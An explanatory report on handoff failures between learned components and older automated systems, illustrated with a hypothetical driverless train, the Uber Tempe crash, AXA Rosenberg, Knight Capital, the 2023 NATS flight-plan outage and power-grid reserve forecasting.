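# Safety failures at the handoff between AI components and older automated systems

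## Learned components, older systems and the boundary between them

Many safety-critical systems, meaning those whose malfunction can injure people or cause other serious loss, now combine learned components with older systems. A learned component is a machine learning model that engineers have fitted to a large set of examples so that it turns inputs such as camera images or weather readings into labels, forecasts or commands. Its output often goes to an older system, which is control software or a written human procedure that people designed before anyone thought of attaching a learned component to it. Railways, power grids, air defense units and stock exchanges all depend on such older systems. Replacing them is slow and expensive, so new components usually have to fit in around them.

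An interface is the boundary where one system's output becomes another's input. It includes the cable or file format, what each value means, how often it arrives and under what conditions it can be relied on. A handoff is the passing of an output, or of the authority to act, across an interface. Each side's assumptions are what must be true of its inputs and surroundings for it to work as specified. Its guarantees are what its builders promise about its outputs while those assumptions hold. Engineers call the assumptions and guarantees a contract when they are written down together in a form that can be checked. A handoff failure occurs when one side's guarantees do not cover the other's assumptions, so the whole system can cause harm even when both sides meet their own specifications.

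### One chain, step by step

A hypothetical driverless train illustrates the general case. Engineers wrote its braking program twenty years ago for a light-beam sensor across the track that outputs only "clear" or "blocked". The railway now adds a camera so that the train can stop for obstacles anywhere ahead.

The chain begins with a sensor that produces twenty images a second, some of them dark or blurred by rain. The learned component, an obstacle detector, gives each image a score between 0 and 1. The braking program cannot accept a score, so a programmer writes a few lines of adapter code that convert any score above 0.8 to "blocked" and everything else to "clear". The braking program therefore receives the same input for a score of 0.79 as for a score of 0.01. This program is the older software, and its original engineers made it wait for half a second of unbroken "blocked" before applying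 the brakes, because birds and leaves used to interrupt the beam for a moment. The chain ends with a physical effect, the braking. On a stock exchange it would end with a trade and a changed price.

Suppose the detector's specification asks it to flag a distant obstacle in 70 percent of images, and it does. A tree lying across a beam blocks it continuously, so with the old sensor the train brakes after half a second. With the detector, the program needs ten flagged images in a row. If each image has an independent chance *p* of a flag, the average wait for *n* flags in a row is (1 − *p*ⁿ) / (*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)) images. For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10 that comes to about 115 images, or nearly six seconds. A train moving at 20 meters a second covers about 115 meters in that time, where it used to cover 10. (The detection rate would rise as the train drew closer, so the real delay would be somewhat shorter.)

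Every component on this train works, but the half-second rule depends on a real obstacle giving an unbroken signal, which the detector's builders never promised. Nobody compared the rule with the detector when the adapter connected them.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) that assuming a system must be safe because its parts are reliable is one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering. She defines reliability as the probability that a thing satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A part that meets its requirements has not failed, even when those requirements are wrong for the larger system.

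Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with hand-written software and no learned component. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off brief spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, and their program shut off the descent engines before the craft had landed. The legs and the software both performed as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and more reliable legs or code would not have prevented it.

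Procedures can fit together just as badly. She describes how the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. He could only assume that a crew member had closed them, but the crew member was asleep.

A safe system can also have an unreliable part. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University, describes how driverless trains operate safely despite imperfect vision. The trains run on fenced-off track, the platform doors open only when a train is in the station, and pressure sensors in the train doors detect a trapped passenger whom the camera missed. Another chapter, *Safety*, borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does,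 the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A tank with a relief valve is safer, even if its walls are thinner.

In the invented train example, raising the detection rate from 70 to 90 percent would cut the average wait to about 19 images, or just under a second. That improvement would probably be expensive, and an engineer who knew why the half-second rule existed could have achieved most of it by changing the rule.

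A software study that involved neither an accident nor a learned component explains much of why nobody knew. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described trying to build Aesop, a tool for software designers, from four existing packages. They had the source code and used each package for its advertised purpose, and other projects had already used all four. They planned on six months and one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was slow and hard to maintain.

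Garlan and colleagues traced almost all of the trouble to conflicting assumptions. Three of the packages each contained a loop meant to control the whole program, and the loops were incompatible. The database treated any two tools working at the same time as a conflict and locked one of them out, although Aesop's tools were supposed to cooperate. The team sorted such assumptions into four groups, covering the nature of the components, the nature of the connections, the overall structure, and the way builders put the system together. Almost none of the assumptions were written down, and the team adds that engineers lacked even a vocabulary for doing so.

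The retrospective *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 2009) argues that adapters and wrappers deal with only a small part of the problem. Developers who tried to wrap an old stand-alone program as a modern service often had to rewrite almost all of it. Although an adapter can change the form of a value, it cannot preserve information that the older system has no place for, such as a score sent to the train's two-valued input.

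### What training changes

The failures described so far could happen between two pieces of ordinary software. Learned components add difficulties of their own. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, gives the fullest general account of these difficulties.

In traditional design, each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, the National Academies committee writes, the specification is a set of training examples, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the model behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) reaches a similar view and proposes that engineers specify limits on behavior instead of correct outputs. "Detect a pedestrian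 in the road" is too vague to be a requirement. Someone has to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the rest of the system can tolerate, a number nobody asked for in the train example.

Learned components also make errors in normal operation. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-labeling benchmark, while safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because ImageNet scores measure errors per image, safety standards usually measure dangerous failures per hour, and the 5 percent figure is old. But the two numbers differ by a factor of fifty million, and the National Academies committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

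Percentages also mislead by implying that mistakes occur at random. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that an obstacle detector could be right 99.99 percent of the time and still miss every wheelchair user. A trained model generally repeats the same mistake on the same input, and models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than a second steel axle. This undermines the train calculation above, which treated each image as an independent trial. Twenty images of the same tree in the same light are nearly identical, so the detector might flag the tree ten times in a row or never, and an average wait of six seconds would describe neither case.

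*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that software failures are systematic, unlike the random wear of hardware. This is true of both ordinary software and learned components, but an engineer can usually trace an ordinary bug to a line of code that departs from a written requirement. A learned component's behavior depends on millions or billions of fitted numbers, so there is no such line to find.

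The National Academies committee regards retraining as unavoidable wherever new kinds of objects keep appearing. It says the operator has to detect the new objects, collect data on them, retrain the model and, where necessary, change the control system too. The older system seldom changes at that pace. A retrained detector could be more accurate on every test and yet give the fallen tree a score of 0.78 where the previous version gave 0.85. The adapter, with its threshold still at 0.8, would then report a clear track. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based machines, warns that one update can invalidate several safeguards at once, and lists deciding which safety claims to retest afterward as an open problem. A model's behavior can also shift without an update. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital will tend to make more errors at a hospital with a different mix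 of patients.

The committee concludes that learned components should report how uncertain they are, in probabilities that match observed frequencies, and that the rest of the system should act on that uncertainty, for instance by slowing down until the camera has a better view. It judges that current components fall short of safety-critical standards. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and barely talk to each other.

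This diagnosis seems right, but the remedy suits new designs better than old ones. The committee's process starts from a catalog of operating scenarios and works down to requirements for each part, balancing the accuracy required of the model against how much the other parts must do to handle its errors. A team that attaches a detector to a twenty-year-old braking program often cannot strike that balance, because the other parts are already built. A program that accepts only "clear" or "blocked" also cannot slow the vehicle in response to an uncertain detection.

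*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, holds that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) It argues that safety science already has the main lesson, which is that good component scores are necessary but do not establish safety. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. For handoffs, the older lesson explains why harm can occur when no part is broken, and the fact that AI components are trained explains why the usual defense, reading both specifications side by side, is so hard to carry out. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), component tests and interface checks remain useful within their scope, but none of them alone justifies a claim about how the whole system will behave over time.

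### Handoff failures and their neighbors

Three other problems often appear in the same accidents, and the train can illustrate each of them.

- Plain model error: the detector's specification requires it to flag fallen trees at 50 meters, and it misses one at 30.
- Over-trust by an operator: an attendant sees the tree on the video feed but leaves the emergency brake alone because the display reads "clear".
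- Cyberattack: an intruder on the train's network deletes the detector's warning before it reaches the brakes.
- Handoff failure: the detector flags the tree as often as its specification requires, and the braking program discards the flags because they are not continuous.

The distinction between model error and handoff failure is less clear than the examples suggest, because it depends on what performance was promised. If the detector's specification permits one miss in a thousand, a single miss is within the specification, and a braking program that allows for none has a faulty assumption. Without a specification, there may be no correct way to classify the miss. Leveson observes that without stated or assumed requirements there can be no failure, because any behavior is acceptable. An investigator may therefore first have to reconstruct what the people on each side of the handoff expected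 the learned component to do.

### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments give the cleanest evidence about handoffs because researchers can hold the older system fixed, swap one component for another, and count the outcomes over thousands of runs. But a simulation contains only the conditions its builders thought of, so it can't test for an assumption nobody thought of. *Physical AI* notes that rare-event tests share this limit. Measured failure rates are also uncertain because, as Burton shows, they depend on how often each kind of input occurs in real operation, which nobody knows exactly for a complex setting.

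Investigated events without a learned component, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, show, often in great detail, how mismatches caused losses. The US ground stop of November 2026 resembles them, though it is too recent for a full investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed it to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Officials denied any link to the agency's new AI system, as Ortutay and Funk (2026) reported in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. Such events are strong evidence about how older systems respond to inputs their designers did not plan for, but they cannot show how often a learned component would produce such inputs or what effect retraining would have.

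The most direct evidence comes from investigated events that involved a learned component. But a single event cannot establish a failure rate, and investigators may be able to determine what a model produced but not why. Few such events have been published. Their small number is only weak evidence that learned components are safe, because some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning, and components that regulators have kept out of service have had little chance to cause accidents.

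## When the two sides read the same value differently

In the train example, the meaning of "blocked" changed when the railway added the camera, and the braking program could not detect the change.

Programmers often guard an interface with a schema, a written description of every field in a message that specifies whether the field holds a number or text and often which values it may take. A schema check is a program that rejects any message that does not fit this description. It works well against missing fields and garbled text, but a value can fit the schema even when its meaning has changed. The number 0.2 fits a numeric field whether the sender means 20 percent or a fifth of one percent. A place name fits even if two places share it. A flag, a yes-or-no field that switches a function on, still fits after programmers have reassigned it to a different function.

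Retraining a learned component can also change what a value means. Most classifiers output a number, and a separate list translates it into a name. Suppose the list is alphabetical, with 0 for bicycle, 1 for pedestrian and 2 for vehicle. If engineers retrain the model to recognize animals as well, "animal" goes to the top of the list and every other number rises by one. A program that still uses the old list will mistake bicycles for pedestrians and pedestrians for vehicles. A schema check would reject only the real vehicles, because their new number, 3, is not on the old list.

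### Units and scaling

A missing conversion from decimals to percentages cost the clients of AXA Rosenberg, an American investment manager, about $217 million. *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm's co-founder, describes software that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. Its Alpha Model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. Its Risk Model separated risks specific to one company from "common factor" risks, which affect many companies that share an industry, a country or a financial profile. An Optimizer then balanced the two models' outputs and recommended a portfolio.

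In April 2007 the firm put a new Risk Model into service, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model sent decimals and others sent percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before it could compare them with the percentages. The programmers' code left some decimals unconverted. The SEC found that, as a result, the Optimizer did not give common factor risks their intended weight, which effectively removed one of the model's main controls on risk.

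Invented figures show how a scaling error can hide a portfolio's risk. Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 100 oil companies. Each share has a yearly volatility (the standard deviation of its return) of 30 percent from company-specific causes and 20 percent from causes common to the oil industry. The company-specific movements mostly cancel out across the 100 holdings, so their variance falls from 30² = 900 to 900/100 = 9. The industry's movements affect all the holdings together, so their variance stays at 20² = 400. The portfolio's volatility is therefore √(9 + 400), or about 20 percent. If the industry figure arrives as 0.20 and the program reads it as 0.20 percent, the result is √(9 + 0.04), or about 3 percent. An optimizer would then treat a large investment in one industry as almost free of risk. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained that their portfolios were too exposed to certain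 industries, and the SEC attributed this partly to the firm's scaling error.

Nobody noticed the cause for 26 months. The software still runs with a wrong risk figure but produces somewhat worse portfolios, and in 2007 to 2009 it was easy to blame poor results on market volatility. Only Barr Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to all the code, so few people could have compared the units on the two sides. An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared the outputs of the next version of the Risk Model with those of the existing one.

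He argued for fixing the error at once. Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the next release. The firm corrected its US portfolios in September 2009 and the others by early November. It didn't tell clients until April 15, 2010, three years after the error began and two weeks after SEC examiners had arrived. The error had affected more than 600 portfolios. Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

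Three firms in the group shared a civil penalty of $25 million, according to NYU's database entry *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reported that investors negotiated a further $65 million and that the firm's assets under management fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients withdrew money over the error. The SEC also found that the group had no reasonable procedures to ensure that the model assessed certain risk factors as intended, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*.

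A risk model of this type is a borderline case of a learned component, because analysts normally estimate its volatilities and correlations from past returns but choose its factors and write its formulas by hand. The SEC's order does not explain how AXA Rosenberg fitted its model. Whether the model counts as learned makes little difference to the handoff, because the error was in hand-written code on the receiving side and would have distorted a neural network's output just as badly.

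### Labels and object identity

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why the car still failed to predict her path.

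The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. A path predictor then combined the goal typical of that label with the object's earlier positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, and the predictor treated it as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the predictor could work out a crossing path from the person's measured speed as long as the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever a label changed, the predictor ignored the object's earlier positions.

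The classifier was probably learned, as object classifiers in such cars usually were by then. The predictor's fixed goals and its rule about earlier positions look like conventional programming, but Uber developed both components, so the predictor is an older system only in a loose sense.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Traveling at 44 mph |
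| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
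| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The longest unbroken run of one label before the emergency lasted 1.1 seconds, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Even then the predictor had her traveling along the next lane, because that was the usual goal of a bicycle. "Bicycle" was a reasonable description of what the sensors had picked up, since she was pushing one. But the predictor used the label as evidence of where she was going. Her steady movement across the road could have corrected that, and with every change of label the predictor discarded the record of it. (Air defense crews face a similar problem with track numbers, as aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988.)

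Those seconds mattered because Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 meters per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 meters per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car traveling at 44.6 mph, or just under 20 meters a second, needs about 42 meters to stop, covering 26 while its braking builds to the maximum and 16 after that. The SUV was about 50 meters away 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left room to stop without braking any harder, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

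By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber's design classed this as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second while the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. No alert sounded when the second began. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if that would still prevent the collision, and by then it would not. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to an estimated 35 mph. But local police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, and braking immediately at that rate would have removed most of its speed before impact.

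Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies told investigators this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case results.

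The crash involved more than a handoff failure. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

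After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added mid-block crossing to a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The newer software also correctly labeled her as a pedestrian, so the simulation cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

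### Reused flags

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its programmers gave an old flag a new meaning. The failure involved no machine-learning component. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to the firm's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and they did not retest it. In 2012 Knight needed a new function for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. Its programmers reused the flag to switch on the new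 function and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. When the program opened on August 1, the value "yes" therefore triggered the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Another part of its order system recorded that the 212 orders were already complete, but did not pass this on to the router.

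Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After trading began, the technology team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, so that "yes" again meant Power Peg on those servers too.

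Rolling back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but it is safe only if the messages still have the meanings that version was built to handle. For example, restoring an earlier classifier would be risky if the downstream programs had already switched to a new list of classes.

Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the firm later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it.

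### Shared names

The program that disrupted UK air traffic on August 28, 2023, also had no learned component, but it was an adapter much like the one in the train example. It translated flight plans from the current European format into one that the UK's National Airspace System could accept. That system was much older than the format, according to an investigation by NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control over the UK. To translate a plan, the adapter had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.

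*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, describes how one flight plan went through this process. An airline had filed a route from Los Angeles to Paris as a list of waypoints, or named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, added more waypoints, as usual, and passed the plan on. The adapter identified the entry point correctly, then searched the longer list for an exit point, accepting a candidate only if its name also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, did not. The third, DVL, did, but it stood for Deauville in France, while the DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

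The adapter had therefore built a route that left UK airspace long before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against hardware faults but not against a mistake in their shared code.

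Each time engineers reconnected the adapter, the message queue sent it the same plan again. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimated that its engineers then found the solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed almost six hours after it had stopped. Until then, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 the adapter typically handled in a busy hour. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the failure disrupted more than 700,000 people's journeys, and the CAA panel put the total cost at around £75 million to £100 million.

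NATS describes the triggering combination of six conditions as extremely rare and very hard to predict. The adapter had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it, but had done so in less than five years. At that rate, a fault that appears once in 15 million messages can be likely to appear during a system's working life. Controllers and airlines also knew about duplicate waypoint names, which affect more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide.

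NATS had written the necessary logic into a design guide for the adapter, but the manufacturer missed it during coding. The tests did not reveal the omission because they checked overall results on large sets of historic and simulated plans. The CAA panel would have expected the manufacturer to test this requirement and NATS to confirm the result, and it recommended a review of NATS's software assurance. The panel's argument is the stronger one, because nobody needed to foresee the six-part combination to test a rule that was already in the guide.

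### What a schema check would have caught

At AXA Rosenberg, a check that numeric fields contained numbers would have passed every value. A range check might have caught the error, because a yearly industry risk of 0.2 percent is implausibly low. A schema that attached a unit to every value would have been more reliable, since the linking code could have rejected a decimal where it required a percentage. The schema would still have missed a decimal that the sender had wrongly marked as a percentage.

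Every Knight server accepted "yes" as a valid value for the flag. If the programmers had created a new flag or put a version number in each message, the eighth server could have rejected the messages as unrecognized. But that server never received the update, so it would also have lacked any check shipped with the new code. Such a check would have had to run elsewhere, either where orders entered the router or on their way out to the exchanges, where pre-trade limits could also have stopped them. No check on the flag would have revealed that Power Peg had lost its counter in 2005.

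The Los Angeles flight plan followed the international rules, so a schema check would rightly have passed it. If a stricter schema had given each waypoint a position as well as a name, the adapter could have told Deauville from Devil's Lake. The adapter detected the contradiction in the route it had built, but it could not set one plan aside and continue with the rest. In its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, NATS accepted that removing the message would have been better than raising a critical error. However, NATS told the CAA panel that stopping was the safest choice at the time, because the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many.

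In Tempe, every label was on the permitted list. A check that compared successive messages could have flagged an object whose label had changed several times in four seconds, and the car might have slowed down as a precaution. But the check could not have supplied the right path. That would have required someone at Uber to write down that "bicycle" described what the sensors had detected, not which way it was moving, and then to notice that the path predictor used the label to infer direction.

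## Forecasts passed to rules that assume a known error

A forecast with the right units and meaning can still cause errors in the system that receives it, because that system is also built around how wrong such forecasts usually are. This can happen in power grids, where operators have to act on forecasts every day because supply must match demand from second to second and many power plants need hours of notice to start.

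### From forecast to reserve

The day before, an operator forecasts the load, or total demand, for each hour and subtracts the wind and solar power it expects. The remainder, called the net load, must come from plants the operator can control. A scheduling program chooses which of those plants to start, a step called commitment. It also sets aside a reserve, spare capacity that can raise or lower output if the forecast is wrong or a plant breaks down.

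Operators usually set the size of the reserve from past forecast errors. A typical rule appears in a draft methodology by ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid. To correct small imbalances, ERCOT buys enough reserve to cover the 95th percentile of net-load forecast errors from the same month of the previous two years. *Uncertainty and Market Simulation Based Cost-Benefit Study for Dynamic Ramp Reserve Requirement* (Huang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method at MISO, the operator for parts of 15 US states and Manitoba, which sets the reserve for 10-minute changes directly from six years of operating data. Both methods work only if future errors resemble past ones.

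Suppose a grid has a load of 30,000 MW, and its forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 450 MW. The operator holds 1,350 MW of upward reserve, or three standard deviations. The probability that demand exceeds the forecast by more than that is 0.00135, or about 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the standard deviation doubles to 900 MW, the same reserve covers only 1.5 standard deviations. The probability rises to 0.067, and the reserve falls short in about 585 hours a year. The average shortfall also grows, from about 127 MW to about 395 MW.

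No alarm sounds at the interface, because the scheduling program receives the number 30,000 in both cases. Operators can still see demand differ from the forecast (unlike the operators in Ohio whose alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout), but by then it may be too late to bring a slow-starting plant online. Running out of reserve doesn't always cause a blackout, since operators can often import power or pay large customers to use less.

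Real errors also deviate from the normal distribution. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, a 2026 analysis of New York data, found that upward and downward errors differ in ways that a symmetric distribution cannot describe. An operator who assumes a normal distribution could therefore know the standard deviation exactly and still buy the wrong amount of reserve in each direction.

### The 2020 lockdowns

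Lockdowns in spring 2020 changed electricity use within days. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how this affected the kind of model that their employer, the French electricity company EDF, used as its main forecasting tool. This learned component adds up fitted curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, along with the load of the previous day and week. The researchers fitted the model to data from 2012 to August 2019 and then tried several ways of adapting it. The average percentage errors were as follows.

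| Forecast | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuous adjustment | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Continuous adjustment, with the lockdown date supplied | | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on lockdown data | | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction learned from Italy | | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
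| Weighted mix of all forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The original model's typical error (root mean square) rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts. A reserve set at three times the earlier error would have been only 1.1 times the later one. The model mostly predicted too much demand, so the immediate risk was a surplus of running plants, not a shortage. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which probably made these errors smaller than an operator's would have been.

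Continuous adjustment relied on a Kalman filter, which revises a model's weights after each new observation. The filter helped much more once the researchers specified a break on March 16 and let the weights change faster from that date. Without the specified break, it treated the first days of lockdown much like ordinary noise.

By contrast, the Italian correction worked best early. It was available from the first morning because Italy had locked down a week earlier, and over the first two days it cut the typical error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and by the second period the forecast was less accurate with the correction than without it. The Saturday forecast was poor on its own, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. Including it in the mix cut the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, which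 was still nearly twice the normal level.

The pandemic also disrupted grid operators' own forecasts. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), over-forecasting by California's grid operator rose from 1.28 percent in April 2019 to 5.39 percent in April 2020. Germany went from an under-forecast of 3.51 percent to an over-forecast of 2.49 percent. A monitor that tracked only the size of the German error would have recorded an improvement, even though the reserve now had to offset a surplus instead of a shortfall. The paper proposes adding mobility data to the model, and *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that a correction of this kind needs very few lockdown observations.

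A model that adapts to a temporary change can make poor forecasts after the change ends. In tests of year-ahead forecasts, *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) found that a model that had adjusted to lockdown demand kept predicting unrealistically low loads for much of the following year.

### Storms and changing demand

A storm can have the same effect in a day. S&P Global (2023) reported that demand on the PJM grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, peaked at about 140,500 MW on December 23, 2022, against a forecast of 127,000 MW. The forecast was about 10 percent too low, though PJM put the error at 8 percent. Operators usually aim for no more than 3 percent. PJM said its model "had never seen the conditions", which combined a record drop in temperature with a holiday and a weekend. MISO, whose forecast model also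 learns from past data, found no comparable December day on record.

PJM withstood the storm because it had planned cautiously. Its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) reports that PJM had called on more than 155,750 MW of capacity, nearly 29,000 MW above the load forecast. Demand exceeded the forecast by just under half of that margin. Plant failures were the greater danger. By the next morning, almost 46,000 MW of capacity was out of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biggest US Grid Saw 23% of Power Plants Fail in Recent Storm* (2023). Cold weather had raised demand and stopped plants at the same time, so a reserve rule that treated those two risks as unrelated would have set the reserve too low.

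In Texas, a software upgrade two weeks before the storm had made ERCOT's main forecasts subtract the effect of holidays twice, according to ERCOT's account in S&P Global. Itron, the supplier, denied that its software was at fault. ERCOT found the anomaly before the storm and switched to a backup, but the backup's models used a single weather provider. An ERCOT forecaster later said the backup's errors were larger than the main system's would have been.

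PJM's forecast was too high in January 2026. Five days ahead, it forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of January 27, but *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, put the storm's highest load below 140,000 MW. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error mainly to temperatures about 6°F warmer than forecast and to the closure of schools and government offices. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., after the handoff and before demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. PJM also had to commit gas plants by Friday morning for a period that ran until Tuesday, because of how the gas market handles weekends. Such an over-forecast wastes money and scarce fuel but is less dangerous than the under-forecast of 2022.

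Some changes in demand have no useful precedent. In May 2026, NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, issued an alert about large computing loads such as data centers (*Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). Some of these loads had cut their consumption within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The alert was not about learned forecasts, but a reserve rule fitted to earlier years would be based on few such events.

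### Learned forecasts of the error

Several operators now use learned components to predict how large the forecast error will be. The British operator's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that a trial predicted reserve needs better than the operator's existing method. MISO has put such a model into operation. According to Ross's *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO*, the model predicts the next day's uncertainty and sets both a reserve requirement and a recommended margin. *Uncertainty Management Panel* (2024), by Crowson, Billo and colleagues, gives MISO's conversion from risk label to margin as 1.6 standard deviations for "low", 2.0 for "medium" and 2.6 for "high".

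Varying the reserve with uncertainty can reduce costs. Huang and colleagues simulated sample hours from MISO's market and found that a reserve covering 86 percent of past errors was cheapest in normal conditions, while one covering 96 percent was cheapest when uncertainty was high. They estimated savings of about half a million dollars a year.

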